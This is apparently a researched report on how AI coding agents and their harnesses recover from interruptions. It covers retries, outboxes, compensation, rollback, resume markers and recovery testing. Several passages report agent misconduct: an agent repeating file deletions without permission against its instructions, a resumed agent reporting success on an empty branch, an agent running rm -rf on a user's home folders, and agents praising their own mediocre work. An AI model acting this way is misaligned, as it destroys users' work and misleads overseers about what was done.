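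*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this approach with simulated business tools. An agent had to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message in one task, and record an invoice in the other. The simulator introduced faults such as timeouts after the agent had sent a request, delays before changes became visible, and actions that only partly took effect.

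One version of the agent retried immediately after an unclear failure. The other checked the system's state before retrying and used idempotency keys. Each figure in the table is the share of 25 runs that had duplicate actions.

| Fault rate | Customer, immediate retry | Customer, check first | Invoice, immediate retry | Invoice, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
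| high | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the highest fault rate, the second version also completed the customer task in every run, compared with 64% for the first. Some of those successful runs still contained duplicates, so a correct final state doesn't prove that each action happened only once.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit for ordinary agents, because the first version was told not to check anything or use keys. But a separate test at the medium fault rate suggests the checks were the most useful part. Always retrying produced duplicates in about 42% of runs. Checking and then retrying if necessary reduced this to 28%, and checking without ever retrying reduced it to 20%. If a user is available, the agent could therefore check once and report what it finds instead of retrying on its own.

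A check has to cover the whole effect of a change. If a migration adds a column and then fills in the currency for old payments, an interruption can leave the column only partly filled. A check that looks only for the column would wrongly confirm that the migration is complete. Mansoor and colleagues had to write the conditions for each task by hand, and a coding agent would need new ones for almost every migration.

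A check can also come too early, because some services take a while to show a change. The tested system therefore allowed "unknown" as an answer and waited before checking again. Even a later check can't rule out that the first request is still on its way when the agent sends the second, but a stable key protects against this.

However, the keys in this experiment would not work after a long interruption, because the system calculated each one partly from the content of the request and a rounded time. An agent that resumed the next morning would produce a different key, even for an identical request.

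### Delaying the effect until the change is accepted

If the harness opens the pull request only after the user accepts the code, an agent that stops before then leaves nothing on GitHub to repair. Two research systems apply this idea more generally.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats each task as a transaction. The agent edits a separate copy of the files, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. Cordon then examines the whole task and either releases the changes or discards them. By default, the agent's commands have no network access, so a script can't bypass the outbox by pushing a branch or posting a message.

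What Cordon does after a crash depends on how far the work had progressed:

- If no command has left a record of running, Cordon can discard the work automatically.
- If a command was under way, a person has to review the state, because Cordon can't establish how much the command did.
- If Cordon had begun to move accepted files into the project, it uses a saved list to finish the move or reverse it.
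- If it had already sent an external request, it sends it again only with evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

The last rule favours omission over repetition, which is sensible for payments and messages.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows with a harmful result, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect took place, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. In 15 separate rollbacks after a bad step, the agent's work could continue correctly every time with Cordon, compared with 12 times with a Git reset followed by a cleanup of untracked files. These results are promising for preventing mistakes, but the tests didn't include a crash while the outbox was sending something.

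*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) separates actions that can be undone from those that can't. Reversible actions, such as a hotel booking that the agent can cancel, happen immediately. Atomix queues irreversible ones, such as emails, and tells the agent that they are queued. It releases the queued actions when the work is complete and no earlier work on the same resources is pending. If the work fails, Atomix deletes the queued emails and cancels the bookings, starting with the most recent.

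The researchers tested this with emails that should never have gone out, because the work behind them later failed or became invalid.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| no protection | 500 |
| compensation alone | 400 |
| Atomix with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |
| restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two other methods also sent no invalid emails but needed more code for each tool. The third row shows how much the result depends on the person classifying the tools.

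Atomix had a less clear advantage at completing tasks. In simulated customer service for a shop, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, it finished 57% of 30 tasks without leftovers or duplicates. Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work achieved a statistically indistinguishable 53%. The other methods achieved between 0% and 7%.

Delaying an action can't close the gap completely, because the harness still has to send the request and record the result. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that Atomix performs each action exactly once after every crash. If Atomix holds two irreversible actions, it has to release them one after the other, and the second can fail after the first has succeeded. Preventing this would require both outside services to support a joint commit, which most don't.

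But delaying external actions does shorten the period of risk. An hour of work might contain a dozen of them, and a halt could leave any of them without a record. An outbox holds these actions until the code is complete, then sends them all within a short period, when the harness already has a list of what it is about to send.

Delay also works poorly when the agent needs the result to continue. The tests for the new `charge()` need the currency column, so the agent can't wait for the user to accept the change before running the migration. But it can run the migration on a disposable copy of the database and leave the shared one alone until the user accepts.

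### Compensation

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one. Database researchers described the method in 1987 under the name "saga", and Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted it for groups of AI agents. Each step T has a matching compensation C. If step number j fails, SagaLLM carries out

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁.

In an example from SagaLLM, a traveller needs flights, two hotels and a train. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the first hotel and then the outbound flight. It also records which steps depend on which others, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip.

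In the payment example, T₁ would apply the migration, T₂ would push the branch and T₃ would open the pull request. If T₃ failed, the harness would undo the earlier steps in reverse order, deleting the branch from the server before removing the currency column, because the new code depends on that column.

The formula leaves out Cⱼ because it assumes that the failed step had no effect. This is unsafe if the failure was a halt in the gap. If the last step was a card payment and no response arrived, the harness could cancel the customer's order without refunding the payment. It has to check whether the payment went through before choosing which steps to compensate.

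A halt can also interrupt compensation, so each compensating action should be idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. Repeating a branch deletion does no harm because the branch is already gone. A refund needs its own idempotency key, because without one a retry may refund the customer twice.

Compensation also does not fully restore the earlier state, because the harness can reverse its own action but not what other people did as a result. If someone has saved payments in euros since the migration, removing the currency column leaves the amounts in place, and the old code then reads them as dollars. A colleague may also have changed another program to use the column.

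Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, including a Thanksgiving dinner disrupted by a late flight and a wedding disrupted by traffic. They describe cases in which ordinary models dropped a constraint or rewrote past events, and explain how SagaLLM's saved history helps. They don't give success rates, and none of the problems involved cancelling a real booking. The study supports keeping a reliable history but gives little evidence of how often compensation works.

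In the Atomix results, compensation alone failed to prevent 400 of the 500 invalid emails, because an email cannot be unsent. When a compensating action fails, Atomix reports the effect as unresolved so that a person can deal with it.

### When a person should approve the action first

Some effects can't be undone by any later action. If the agent pushes a password to a public repository, deleting the commit doesn't remove the copies that others have made, so the owner has to change the password. A deleted database can't be recovered without a backup. Withdrawing a faulty package doesn't remove it from the computers where people have installed it.

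For actions like these, human approval beforehand is better protection than any plan to repair the damage. Approval works best when the action is rare and the request shows exactly what will happen. A user is more likely to spot a mistake in "Delete the production database `payments`" than in "run `cleanup.sh`". If the agent doesn't need to delete databases, giving it credentials that don't allow deletion is safer still.

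Approval is less useful for small, reversible changes. Removing an unwanted column from a development database that nobody else uses takes seconds, so asking before every migration there would mostly be a nuisance. Many experienced users already turn on automatic approval, and more prompts would probably push others to do the same.

An approval should also apply to one action only. Cordon ties each approval to a particular action, destination and period. This limit matters after a rollback because the agent may return to a point where it has permission but no record of having used it. Zheng and colleagues tested single-use approvals for deleting a customer's data. Both attempts to reuse an approval after a restore succeeded when the server checked only whether it was genuine, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used approvals.

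Approval doesn't make up for the missing record either. The user had approved the payment that the LangGraph workflow made twice, so an approved action still needs a stable key. If the receiving service doesn't accept keys and offers no way to check what happened, the harness should show the user the unfinished entry and let them decide whether to try again.

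## Resuming, keeping or discarding interrupted work

After an agent is interrupted, someone has to decide whether to finish its change, discard it or set it aside. A person or agent who didn't follow the work first has to find out what happened. Investigating carries some risk, because a test run or a careless Git command can overwrite the only copy of an unfinished edit.

### A recovery procedure

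The following order protects the unfinished work while someone examines it:

1. End any processes the agent left running, and check for stale Git locks.
2. Save the current files under a rescue reference before changing anything.
3. Compare the saved files with the last checkpoint and the last commit.
4. Use the harness's log of tool calls to attribute each difference to the agent, the user or another program.
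5. Check for external effects, then rerun the tests.
6. Finish the change, revert it or set it aside.
7. Record the decision where the next session will read it.

A rescue reference is a Git name that points to a copy of the files as they were when the agent stopped. To create one, the harness copies Git's index to a temporary file and sets the environment variable `GIT_INDEX_FILE` to that file's path. `git add -A` then stages all changed and untracked files in the temporary index. `git write-tree` and `git commit-tree` turn them into a commit, and `git update-ref refs/rescue/currency` gives the commit a name. The user's files, branches and staged changes stay as they were, and an ordinary `git push` doesn't upload the rescue commit.

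`git stash` is less suitable because it removes the changes from the folder and by default leaves out untracked files such as `0007.sql`. Neither method saves ignored files or the database by default, so the harness has to copy those separately.

### The procedure in the payment example

Suppose the harness has a checkpoint from just before the agent's first edit. The harness stops the test runner and the temporary payment service, saves the rescue copy and makes two comparisons.

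| File | From last commit to checkpoint | From checkpoint to rescue copy | In the tool log | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `billing.py` | same | changed | edit | agent |
| `api.py` | one new line | changed | edit | user, then agent |
| `0007.sql` | absent | created | edit | agent |
| `worker.py` | same | changed | `sed` command | probably the agent |
| `reports.py`, `test_billing.py` | same | same | nothing | nobody |

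To check the attribution, the harness can repeat the logged edits on a copy of the checkpoint. Any remaining difference between that copy and the current files must come from a shell command, the user or another program.

Other programs may also have changed the files. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied nine features that they had built with Claude Code in seven projects, including software, books and a research paper. The main agent listed every file's path, size and modification time before each round of work, then compared the list again after each block of tasks. It reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, and a cloud-sync program had caused six of them.

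The next step is to run the tests, and some failures are expected because `test_billing.py` still contains the old calls. Running the same tests on the checkpoint shows which failures are new. That run needs a separate worktree and database, because the development database already has the new column.

| Decision | Files | Development database |
|---|---|---|
| finish | update `reports.py` and `test_billing.py` | keep the column |
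| revert | restore the four changed files from the checkpoint | remove the column before deleting `0007.sql` |
| set aside | commit the agent's changes to a branch, then restore the folder | remove the column, or keep a separate copy for the branch |

If the four changes look right, finishing is probably the best choice, since only two files remain. If the user sets the work aside on a branch, the branch should leave out the line they wrote themselves in `api.py`, which belongs to other work.

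### Why an agent's own cleanup is risky

An agent that resumes in a messy folder may try to tidy it with Git. In the payment example, `git reset --hard` would remove the user's line in `api.py` along with the agent's changes, but leave the untracked `0007.sql`. `git clean -fd` would then delete `0007.sql` and any new files the user hadn't committed. Adding `-x` would also delete ignored files such as `.env`.

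`git status` would then show a clean folder, and an agent could easily mistake that for success. The Cursor user whose sub-agents shared one folder lost uncommitted policy files to the same commands.

An agent can also treat permission for one cleanup as permission for later ones. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, the researchers approved deleting a batch of temporary files from the sync program. The agent later deleted similar files in two rounds without asking, although its instructions prohibited it from undoing undeclared changes by itself. Those files were worthless, but an agent could make the same assumption about a user's untracked notes.

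It is safer to save a rescue reference first, then restore named files from a known checkpoint. A harness can save a rescue reference automatically before any `reset` or `clean` command it recognises.

### Marking the interruption in the conversation

When a user interrupted Codex before early 2026, the harness notified the user's interface but added nothing to the conversation the model received. OpenAI's *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns* (change number 9043) explains that the model couldn't tell on the next turn that someone had stopped the work. It might continue or repeat earlier actions, such as opening a pull request again.

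Codex now adds a hidden message that identifies the interrupted turn, with instructions not to continue or repeat that work unless the user explicitly asks. The message also includes a warning that stopped commands "may have partially executed" and an instruction to check the current state before retrying. Codex writes the message to disk before it announces the interruption, and keeps it during compaction, when it replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space.

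OpenAI's test for the change interrupts a command and confirms that the next request contains the marker. The test uses a simulated model, so it doesn't measure whether real models follow the instruction. In a power failure, the harness stops before it can write a marker, but on restart it could add one if the last turn has no closing message.

The marker doesn't list changed files or external effects, so the next session needs more information. For the payment example, a useful note might read:

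> The user stopped the currency task during the tests. The agent had changed `billing.py`, `api.py`, `worker.py` and `0007.sql`. One line in `api.py` belongs to the user. The migration has already run on the development database. `reports.py` and `test_billing.py` still need changes. Nobody has checked the `sed` replacement in `worker.py`. A copy of the files is at `refs/rescue/currency`.

This also prevents the agent from treating the restored conversation as an accurate description of the files.

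### Bob's list of modified files

The harness that runs the autonomous agent Bob writes a "salvage manifest" when a session runs out of time before committing. The manifest lists all the modified files but not what the session was trying to do. In one case, Bob guessed from the changes that the earlier session had been copying settings from a template project and had stopped partway.

Bob committed the journal entries and task records, which were complete on their own. It left the changes to the build settings and the shared package uncommitted, and put off deciding about some hidden configuration files until someone could investigate. This was cautious, but the risky changes stayed in the folder, where a later session would have even less context for judging them. Moving them to a separate branch would have preserved them while clearing them from the folder.

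Bob suggests adding the session's last output to the manifest and marking the start and end of each large operation in a journal. A start mark without an end mark would reveal an unfinished operation even after a crash. Bob also suggests returning to the last commit when a session can't complete a large change. That may work for an agent with its own folder, but in the payment example it would remove the user's line.

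### A resumed agent that reported success on an empty branch

A list of completed steps can be worse than no list if the work is gone. *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything* describes such a case in GZA, a tool that runs each coding task in its own worktree. Agents had instructions not to commit until the tests passed, and GZA deleted the worktree when a task ended, even if it had failed.

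One agent completed most of its to-do list and then reached its turn limit. It hadn't written the tests yet, so it had committed nothing, and its work existed only in its worktree. The resumed agent received a new, clean worktree and the to-do list with most steps already ticked off. It postponed step 7, ticked off step 8 and reported success after seven turns. A code review then found that the branch contained no changes.

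The developer made four main changes to GZA:

- When a task fails, GZA commits whatever exists, skipping the checks that might reject unfinished code.
- A resumed agent must compare the to-do list with the branch before it continues.
- Worktrees remain after a task ends, in a temporary folder that the operating system eventually clears.
- Each attempt gets its own ID, because the resumed run had overwritten the first run's logs.

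The first change would have saved the work in this case, and committing unfinished code does little harm on a branch that only the agent uses. But the change works only if GZA is still running after the failure. If the computer loses power, the work survives only if the worktree does, and the worktree is in a temporary folder, which isn't reliable storage.

### Progress files and regular commits

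Long tasks produce similar problems even when nothing interrupts the agent, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes two common failures when Claude built a web application over several sessions. Sometimes the agent attempted too much and reached its text limit partway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent might see that much of the application existed and declare the whole job finished.

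In Anthropic's solution, the first session creates a startup script, a progress file called `claude-progress.txt`, an initial Git commit and a list of required features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. Each later session makes a limited amount of progress, updates the records and leaves code that another developer could build on.

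The feature list is in JSON, a structured data format that Anthropic's team chose because the models were less likely to overwrite it, according to notes from AI Engineer on a 2026 talk. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* recommends structured files for test results and ordinary text for progress notes. It also suggests starting each new session by reading these files and the Git log, then running a basic test of the whole application before adding anything.

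If an agent updates its progress file only at the end of a session, an interruption leaves the file out of date just when someone needs it. The agent should therefore update the file after each stage and commit it together with the code it describes. Restoring that commit then restores both the code and a progress file that matches it, whereas GZA's to-do list survived without the code.

A harness can keep its own record as well. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores its event log outside both the harness and the container where Claude edits files. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. If the container fails, Claude receives an error and can ask for a new container. That container starts from a standard setup, so the log may describe edits that existed only in the old one.

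### How well agents resume

Even when all the files survive, agents often do worse after working on something else. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 programming tasks from 19 Python projects, with each task divided into several requests. In one version, the agent received all of a task's requests in a row. In the other, it worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same project between those requests. Each task had its own folder, and the main task's requests and final tests were the same in both versions.

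Across seven combinations of model and harness, agents solved an average of 45.7% of the tasks without switching tasks and 34.2% with switching. The difference ranged from 6 to 15 percentage points. It averaged 8.1 points when the other tasks involved the same part of the project and 14.9 when they involved different parts, although the two groups had different main tasks.

Agents sometimes mixed up requirements or lost track of what they had done. One agent planned to submit changes from several tasks' folders together. When agents returned to the main task, the resumed stages alone used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as a complete uninterrupted session, probably in part because the harness kept resending the history of the other tasks.

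Chang and colleagues then built a context manager for OpenCode. One part selects the history relevant to the current task, and the other keeps a short record of the task's goal, constraints, progress and remaining work. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Model | No switching | Switching | Switching, relevant history only | Switching, relevant history and task record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
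| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 42.5% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% |

With both parts, switching made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from removing irrelevant history, so starting a new conversation with a good note may work better than continuing a long one. But the switches came between requests, when no command was running, so the experiment measures how well agents remember a task. It doesn't cover the truncated files and still-running processes that a real interruption can leave behind.

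Abdo and Brom's records come from real interruptions. In their workflow, the agent ticks off tasks and keeps an execution log. One book revision continued through eight rounds over 15 days, and a video-analysis program took nine rounds over six days. In three projects, a session ran out of space and the work continued from an automatic summary, the ticked tasks and the log.

In one of those projects, however, the log still marked a round as "in execution" after all work had stopped. The workflow required the next session to settle this with the user. A later session asked where the work had stopped but never closed the round. Instead of relying on the agent for this, a harness could record the process ID and the time of the last activity, then check both when it restarts.

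Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users, and had no comparison group. Their study is good evidence that work can continue from such records, but it doesn't measure how much the records help.

### Restarting an agent from its workspace

A harness can also restart an interrupted agent without any of the old conversation. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, used Codex to play the abstract puzzle games in the public benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Half the games took more than about four and a half hours, the longest took 53 hours, and Codex sometimes crashed or froze during these runs.

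A separate program, the supervisor, restarted the agent after an unexpected exit or 30 minutes without activity, up to ten times per game. The game, the record of earlier moves and the agent's files survived each restart. The new agent received the original instructions and was asked to work out the current situation from its files and the game. Recovery was easier than in an ordinary repository because the game had an authoritative record of every move and the agent had been told to keep a written description of the rules.

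If a failure made even one of the 25 games in a set unrecoverable, Rodionov discarded and repeated the whole set, because an agent that struggles takes longer and so has more time to run into a crash. Repeating only the interrupted games could have replaced difficult, low-scoring runs with luckier ones. Rodionov doesn't compare restarted games with uninterrupted ones, and such a comparison would need care for the same reason.

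The 30-minute limit would also need adjusting for programming, since a long test run can look frozen if it prints nothing.

### When the user changes the instructions

Many users interrupt an agent to correct it, and the correction may make some of its finished work wrong but leave the rest useful. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to separate the two. The system records which data each step read and which earlier steps that step depended on. When the user changes an instruction, REVISE stops or repeats the steps that depend on the changed part and keeps the others. It rechecks the kept results before releasing them.

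Suppose the user stops the agent in the payment example to say that the background process should keep charging only in dollars. The change to `worker.py` is now wrong, and the test results are out of date because the tests used that file. The changes to `billing.py`, `api.py` and `0007.sql` are still valid. If the user had instead asked for a different way to store currencies, almost everything might need to change.

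In tests on two workflow toolkits, REVISE made 41% to 56% fewer model calls than a complete restart. All 15,939 test runs gave the same result as a system that always used the latest instructions. The savings were smaller on real code. In replays of five code-review tasks, REVISE repeated about 13% less work than a simpler method that redoes everything after the first affected step, but it did not clearly save time.

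The method depends on a complete record of what each step read. In 48 runs without a detailed record, REVISE restarted everything. Shell commands leave gaps in a coding agent's record, so a cautious system would often have to restart everything too. Qi and colleagues also didn't test recovery from crashes.

### Continuing or starting again

Continuing saves the work the agent has already done, but it may also preserve a mistake that is harder to find later. The remaining work costs about the same either way, so a rough comparison needs only four quantities. Let D be the cost of redoing the finished part, I the extra cost of inspecting it, p the chance that it contains a mistake the inspection misses, and E the cost of that mistake. Continuing is cheaper if

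I + pE < D.

Suppose the agent took six minutes to change the four files, inspecting them takes three, and a missed mistake would add 20. With a 10% chance of such a mistake, continuing takes five minutes on average, which is slightly better than starting again. With a 20% chance, it takes seven, so starting again is better. A new attempt can also contain mistakes, so the probability should count only the additional risk from keeping the old work.

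For a typical turn of less than a minute, starting again is usually simplest. After an hour of work, continuing is more attractive, especially if the agent committed working versions along the way. KC and Budathoki's experiment showed that interrupted work may already be correct, so running the tests before discarding anything is worthwhile.

The choice also depends on why the agent stopped. A power failure or a spending limit is little evidence of the quality of the work. If the user stopped the agent because it had misunderstood the task, the existing code and the conversation are both more likely to contain that misunderstanding. A new session with a corrected request avoids both. A note on what went wrong can still help, as it did for the agents in *AgentRewind*.

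The GZA developer considers starting again a good alternative to resuming if repeating the agent's actions is safe and the delay is acceptable. However, the interrupted agent's changes may still be in place. In the payment example, someone first has to remove the currency column or tell the new agent about it.

If the work continues, a different agent should preferably inspect it. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre, and that it was easier to make a separate reviewing agent sceptical than to make the original agent self-critical. The reviewer should receive the user's request and the rescue copy, but not the first agent's claims about what it had finished.

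## What public reports show about recovery

Most of the evidence so far comes from research prototypes and staged experiments. Evidence from products people rely on is harder to find, because the makers of coding agents seldom publish measurements of what happens when people use undo or resume. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected public reports instead. Of 128 reports of a recovery mechanism in real use, 19 describe a full recovery.

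### How the study graded 50 systems

The study covers 12 persistent runtimes (open-source programs that run agents for long periods, such as OpenHands and n8n), 26 coding harnesses and 12 research runtimes. Hapuarachchi set the rules before the first search, logged 21 later departures from them, and accepted evidence up to 9 November 2026.

The rules list eight mechanisms: resuming from a checkpoint, retries and timeouts, rollback, compensation, validation gates (checks that work must pass before it continues), human approval or interruption, sandboxing, and trace logs. The study grades each of the 400 combinations of system and mechanism by its strongest public evidence. From lowest to highest, the grades are no evidence, documentation, a demonstration, a published measurement, and a report from an identifiable person who used the mechanism on real work. Feature requests and general remarks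 about habits don't count as real use. For each real use, the study also records whether the run recovered.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each graded every system without seeing the other's results. They gave the same grade in 298 of the 400 cases. An AI adjudicator then settled the disagreements without knowing which model had given which answer, and a further check changed 10 labels. Finally, Hapuarachchi compared every label and outcome with the cited evidence.

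### Which mechanisms recovered the run

Besides the 19 full recoveries, the study counts 54 partial recoveries, 45 failures and 10 unclear outcomes.

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| trace logs | 25 | 7 |
| human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| rollback | 15 | 1 |
| retries, sandboxes and validation gates | 39 | 3 |
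| compensation | 0 | 0 |

Of the other 26 reports of resuming, 13 describe partial recoveries and 13 describe failures. None of the reports on trace logs describes an outright failure, but comparing logs with rollback is a little unfair because a person has to read the log, work out what went wrong and make the repair. People who mention a log in a bug report also tend to have found something useful in it.

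Human approval failed nine times and succeeded seven times. Some users stopped an agent that was stuck in a loop, while others approved more than they intended. One Gemini CLI user asked the agent to set up a new project and chose "allow always" when a package installation got stuck. The agent then ran the deletion command `rm -rf` on the user's home folders. Approving only the installation command would not have allowed the deletion.

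### Undo that removed too much or too little

An Aider user ran `/undo` to remove a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work too. According to Aider's documentation, committing pending changes before an edit "makes sure you never lose your work", but Aider does this only for files it is about to edit. For example, if Aider committed a bad change to `billing.py` while the user had an uncommitted correction in `reports.py`, the old `/undo` could erase the correction even though Aider had never changed `reports.py`.

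Aider has very probably fixed this fault. According to Aider's *Releases*, version 0.27.0, from March 2024, limited `/undo` to the files in the last commit so that it would not "stomp other dirty files". The entry doesn't name the user's report, but it describes the same fault. Aider's developers therefore apparently fixed the fault in one of the study's leading examples more than two and a half years before the cutoff.

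Hapuarachchi writes that the mechanism in cases like this worked exactly as its makers intended. That description fits Codex's former undo better than it fits Aider. Codex's tests required undo to overwrite a user's later edits, while Aider's developers treated the loss as a bug.

Reversing a rollback can also destroy work. *Unrevert from subdirectory overwrites files in other directories with stale versions*, a January 2026 report by ryanwyler, describes a fault in OpenCode's "undo revert" button. If the user had started OpenCode in a subfolder, the button could replace files elsewhere in the project with weeks-old versions. Sessions in different folders shared one snapshot index, and the button restored every file in it. OpenCode now advises users to commit or back up important work before undoing anything in a folder with uncommitted changes.

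A Kilo Code user found that its revert feature undid the main agent's edits but left its sub-agents' edits in place. This can leave a mix of old and new code, as Claude Code's rewind does after a change made with `sed`.

It is unclear whether Kilo has fixed this. Two of its 2026 changes sound related but deal with other problems. In April, Kilo merged a fix by IamCoder18 (2026) for a "Revert to here" button that left files unchanged. A July release, described in Kilo Code's *Kilo-Org/kilocode v7.4.13*, makes it clearer to users when reverting a conversation won't restore their files.

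Cursor had the same gap in the spring of 2026. Replying to *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a bug report on its forum, the company called it a known issue and recommended `git reset`. Without options, that command changes only the index, not the files, while `--hard` would also discard the user's own uncommitted work. The thread later closed automatically with no fix announced there. Claude Code's documentation warns of a similar limit, so users who delegate work to sub-agents should check the diff after any rollback.

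### Sessions that would not resume

Hapuarachchi describes two typical complaints about resuming. Some sessions could continue only after the user deleted stale locks by hand, and others resumed without their settings.

When a harness is killed, its session lock can remain, as Git's index lock can. The harness then won't open the saved session, even if it is complete. If the lock contained the old harness's process ID and start time, a new harness could check whether the lock was safe to remove.

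Missing settings are harder to notice because the session appears to work. If the lost setting was a list of commands that need approval, for example, the resumed agent might run them without asking. A harness should save the settings with the session and show the user any that have changed.

### Research guarantees that no product offers

None of the 38 harnesses and persistent runtimes offers compensation for the effects of an agent's actions. Langflow and Letta come closest, but when a later step fails, they clean up only the records they wrote themselves. If an agent adds a column by applying the wrong migration, the user still has to remove the column or ask the agent to do it.

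A harness can provide a matching reverse action for a hotel booking, as the research systems do. But a coding agent can run any shell command, and most commands have no ready-made reverse action. Products therefore rely on approvals and sandboxes to prevent unwanted effects, and on checkpoints to restore local files.

The developers of the 12 research runtimes, by contrast, state 56 recovery guarantees, including 12 with a formal definition or proof, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone relying on any of these guarantees in everyday work. For 11 of the runtimes, the only evidence came from benchmarks or demonstrations. The exception is AgentScope, a general toolkit for building agents, whose evidence of real use comes from its vendor. Hapuarachchi helped to create one of the runtimes, a compensation tool called RAC, and graded it from public sources only.

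### Why the figures are not failure rates

For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is GitHub issues. People usually open issues when something has broken, and hardly anyone opens one to report that undo worked, so it would be wrong to conclude that rollback fails 14 times out of 15.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Let *s* be the true share of rollbacks that fully succeed, and let *k* be how many times likelier a user is to report a bad outcome than a good one. The ratio of good to bad reports is then

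s / (k(1 − s)).

The study includes one good report of rollback and 14 others. If *s* is the share of rollbacks that succeed and *k* is how many times likelier users are to report a bad outcome than a good one, then *s*/(1 − *s*) = *k*/14. Half of all rollbacks succeed if *k* is 14, and about 99% do if *k* is 1,000. Nobody knows *k*, so the public reports are consistent with rollback being either reliable or unreliable.

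Each of the 128 reports stands for one combination of system and mechanism, not a sampled user, so a product with hundreds of failed resumes counts the same as one with a single failure. A report can also describe a version that nobody uses any more, as in the Aider case. Only seven of the 50 systems, including OpenCode and Hermes Agent, had public evidence of sustained use that an outsider could attribute to a particular operator, and for six of the seven, that evidence is one operator's own account.

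The models' grading adds some uncertainty. In 35 of the 128 cases, which is a lot, they agreed that someone had used a mechanism but disagreed about the outcome. The agreement figures compare one model with another, and no second person graded the evidence independently. But grading errors would have to be large to change the overall finding. Even if all 10 unclear cases were full recoveries, there would be 29 full recoveries out of 128.

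The reports are most useful as a list of things that can go wrong. One credible case is enough to show that undo can erase a user's work, and a harness maker can turn each case into a test. The finding that products don't offer compensation is also fairly reliable because it doesn't depend on who complains, although a limited search could have missed a product that does.

### How to measure recovery properly

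*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, finds that researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never measure how well it works. The survey recommends borrowing measures from databases. A recovery-point objective limits how much recent work a system can lose, and a recovery-time objective limits how long recovery can take. If an agent halts after 20 minutes and the user can return only to minute 14, six minutes of work are lost.

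Several experiments have covered parts of the problem. Wu, Chang and colleagues added crashes at random points to recorded runs, and Shi killed a real program at chosen points, but neither test included a user who was editing the same files. A fuller test would stop real harnesses during live tasks and compare the results with a known correct state:

1. Set up each task on a virtual machine with a database and a simulated GitHub server that logs every request. A script plays the user and adds a line to `api.py` before the agent starts.
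2. Let the agent finish some runs without interruption, to measure how often it succeeds anyway.
3. In the other runs, halt the agent at a random time. Use the stop button in some, and in others kill the harness, cut the network connection or switch off the virtual machine.
4. Have the script edit another line, as a user might after an interruption.
5. Use the product's own undo or resume function with its default settings.
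6. Compare the files, the user's lines, the database, the server's log and the running processes with the correct state.

The correct state depends on whether the test is of rollback or of resuming.

| What to compare | After a rollback | After resuming and finishing |
|---|---|---|
| agent's changes | gone | complete, and pass tests the agent has not seen |
| user's two lines | both present | both present |
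| currency column | removed, or listed as left over | present once, with complete data |
| pull request | closed, or listed as left over | exactly one |
| old test processes | none | none |

The expected files for a rollback are exactly those at the checkpoint, with the user's later line added. A resumed agent may write a different but equally good program, so comparing its files with one fixed set would be too strict. The separate rows are still necessary because a program can pass every test even after the harness has deleted the user's line or opened two pull requests.

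*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) suggests also judging what the harness chooses to restore. Suppose the tests had already rejected a checkpoint that contained the wrong `sed` replacement, and the rules forbade restoring rejected versions. If the harness restores that checkpoint anyway and the agent happens to repair the mistake, a test that scores only the finished code would miss the harness's wrong choice.

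Halting the agent at random times simulates ordinary interruptions but rarely hits the most dangerous moments. In an hour-long run, only about one random halt in 3,600 would land during a one-second request to GitHub. The test therefore also needs halts at chosen points, such as between two file replacements or between taking an action and recording it. Researchers should report the two sets of results separately, because combining them would make failures look far more common than they are.

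Even a harness that never failed would need many trials to show that it is reliable. If *n* independent halts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. Establishing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 halts without a failure, or 12,000 runs for 10 harnesses and four kinds of halt. The researchers could reduce the work by taking a snapshot of the whole virtual machine at the moment of the halt, including the database and the simulated server, then trying undo, resume and a fresh start from the same state.

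The results would also go out of date quickly, because harnesses change from week to week. A harness maker could run a smaller version before each release, with one test for every fault that users have reported. A test on a project with two folders and an old snapshot, for instance, could have caught the OpenCode fault before it overwrote anyone's files.
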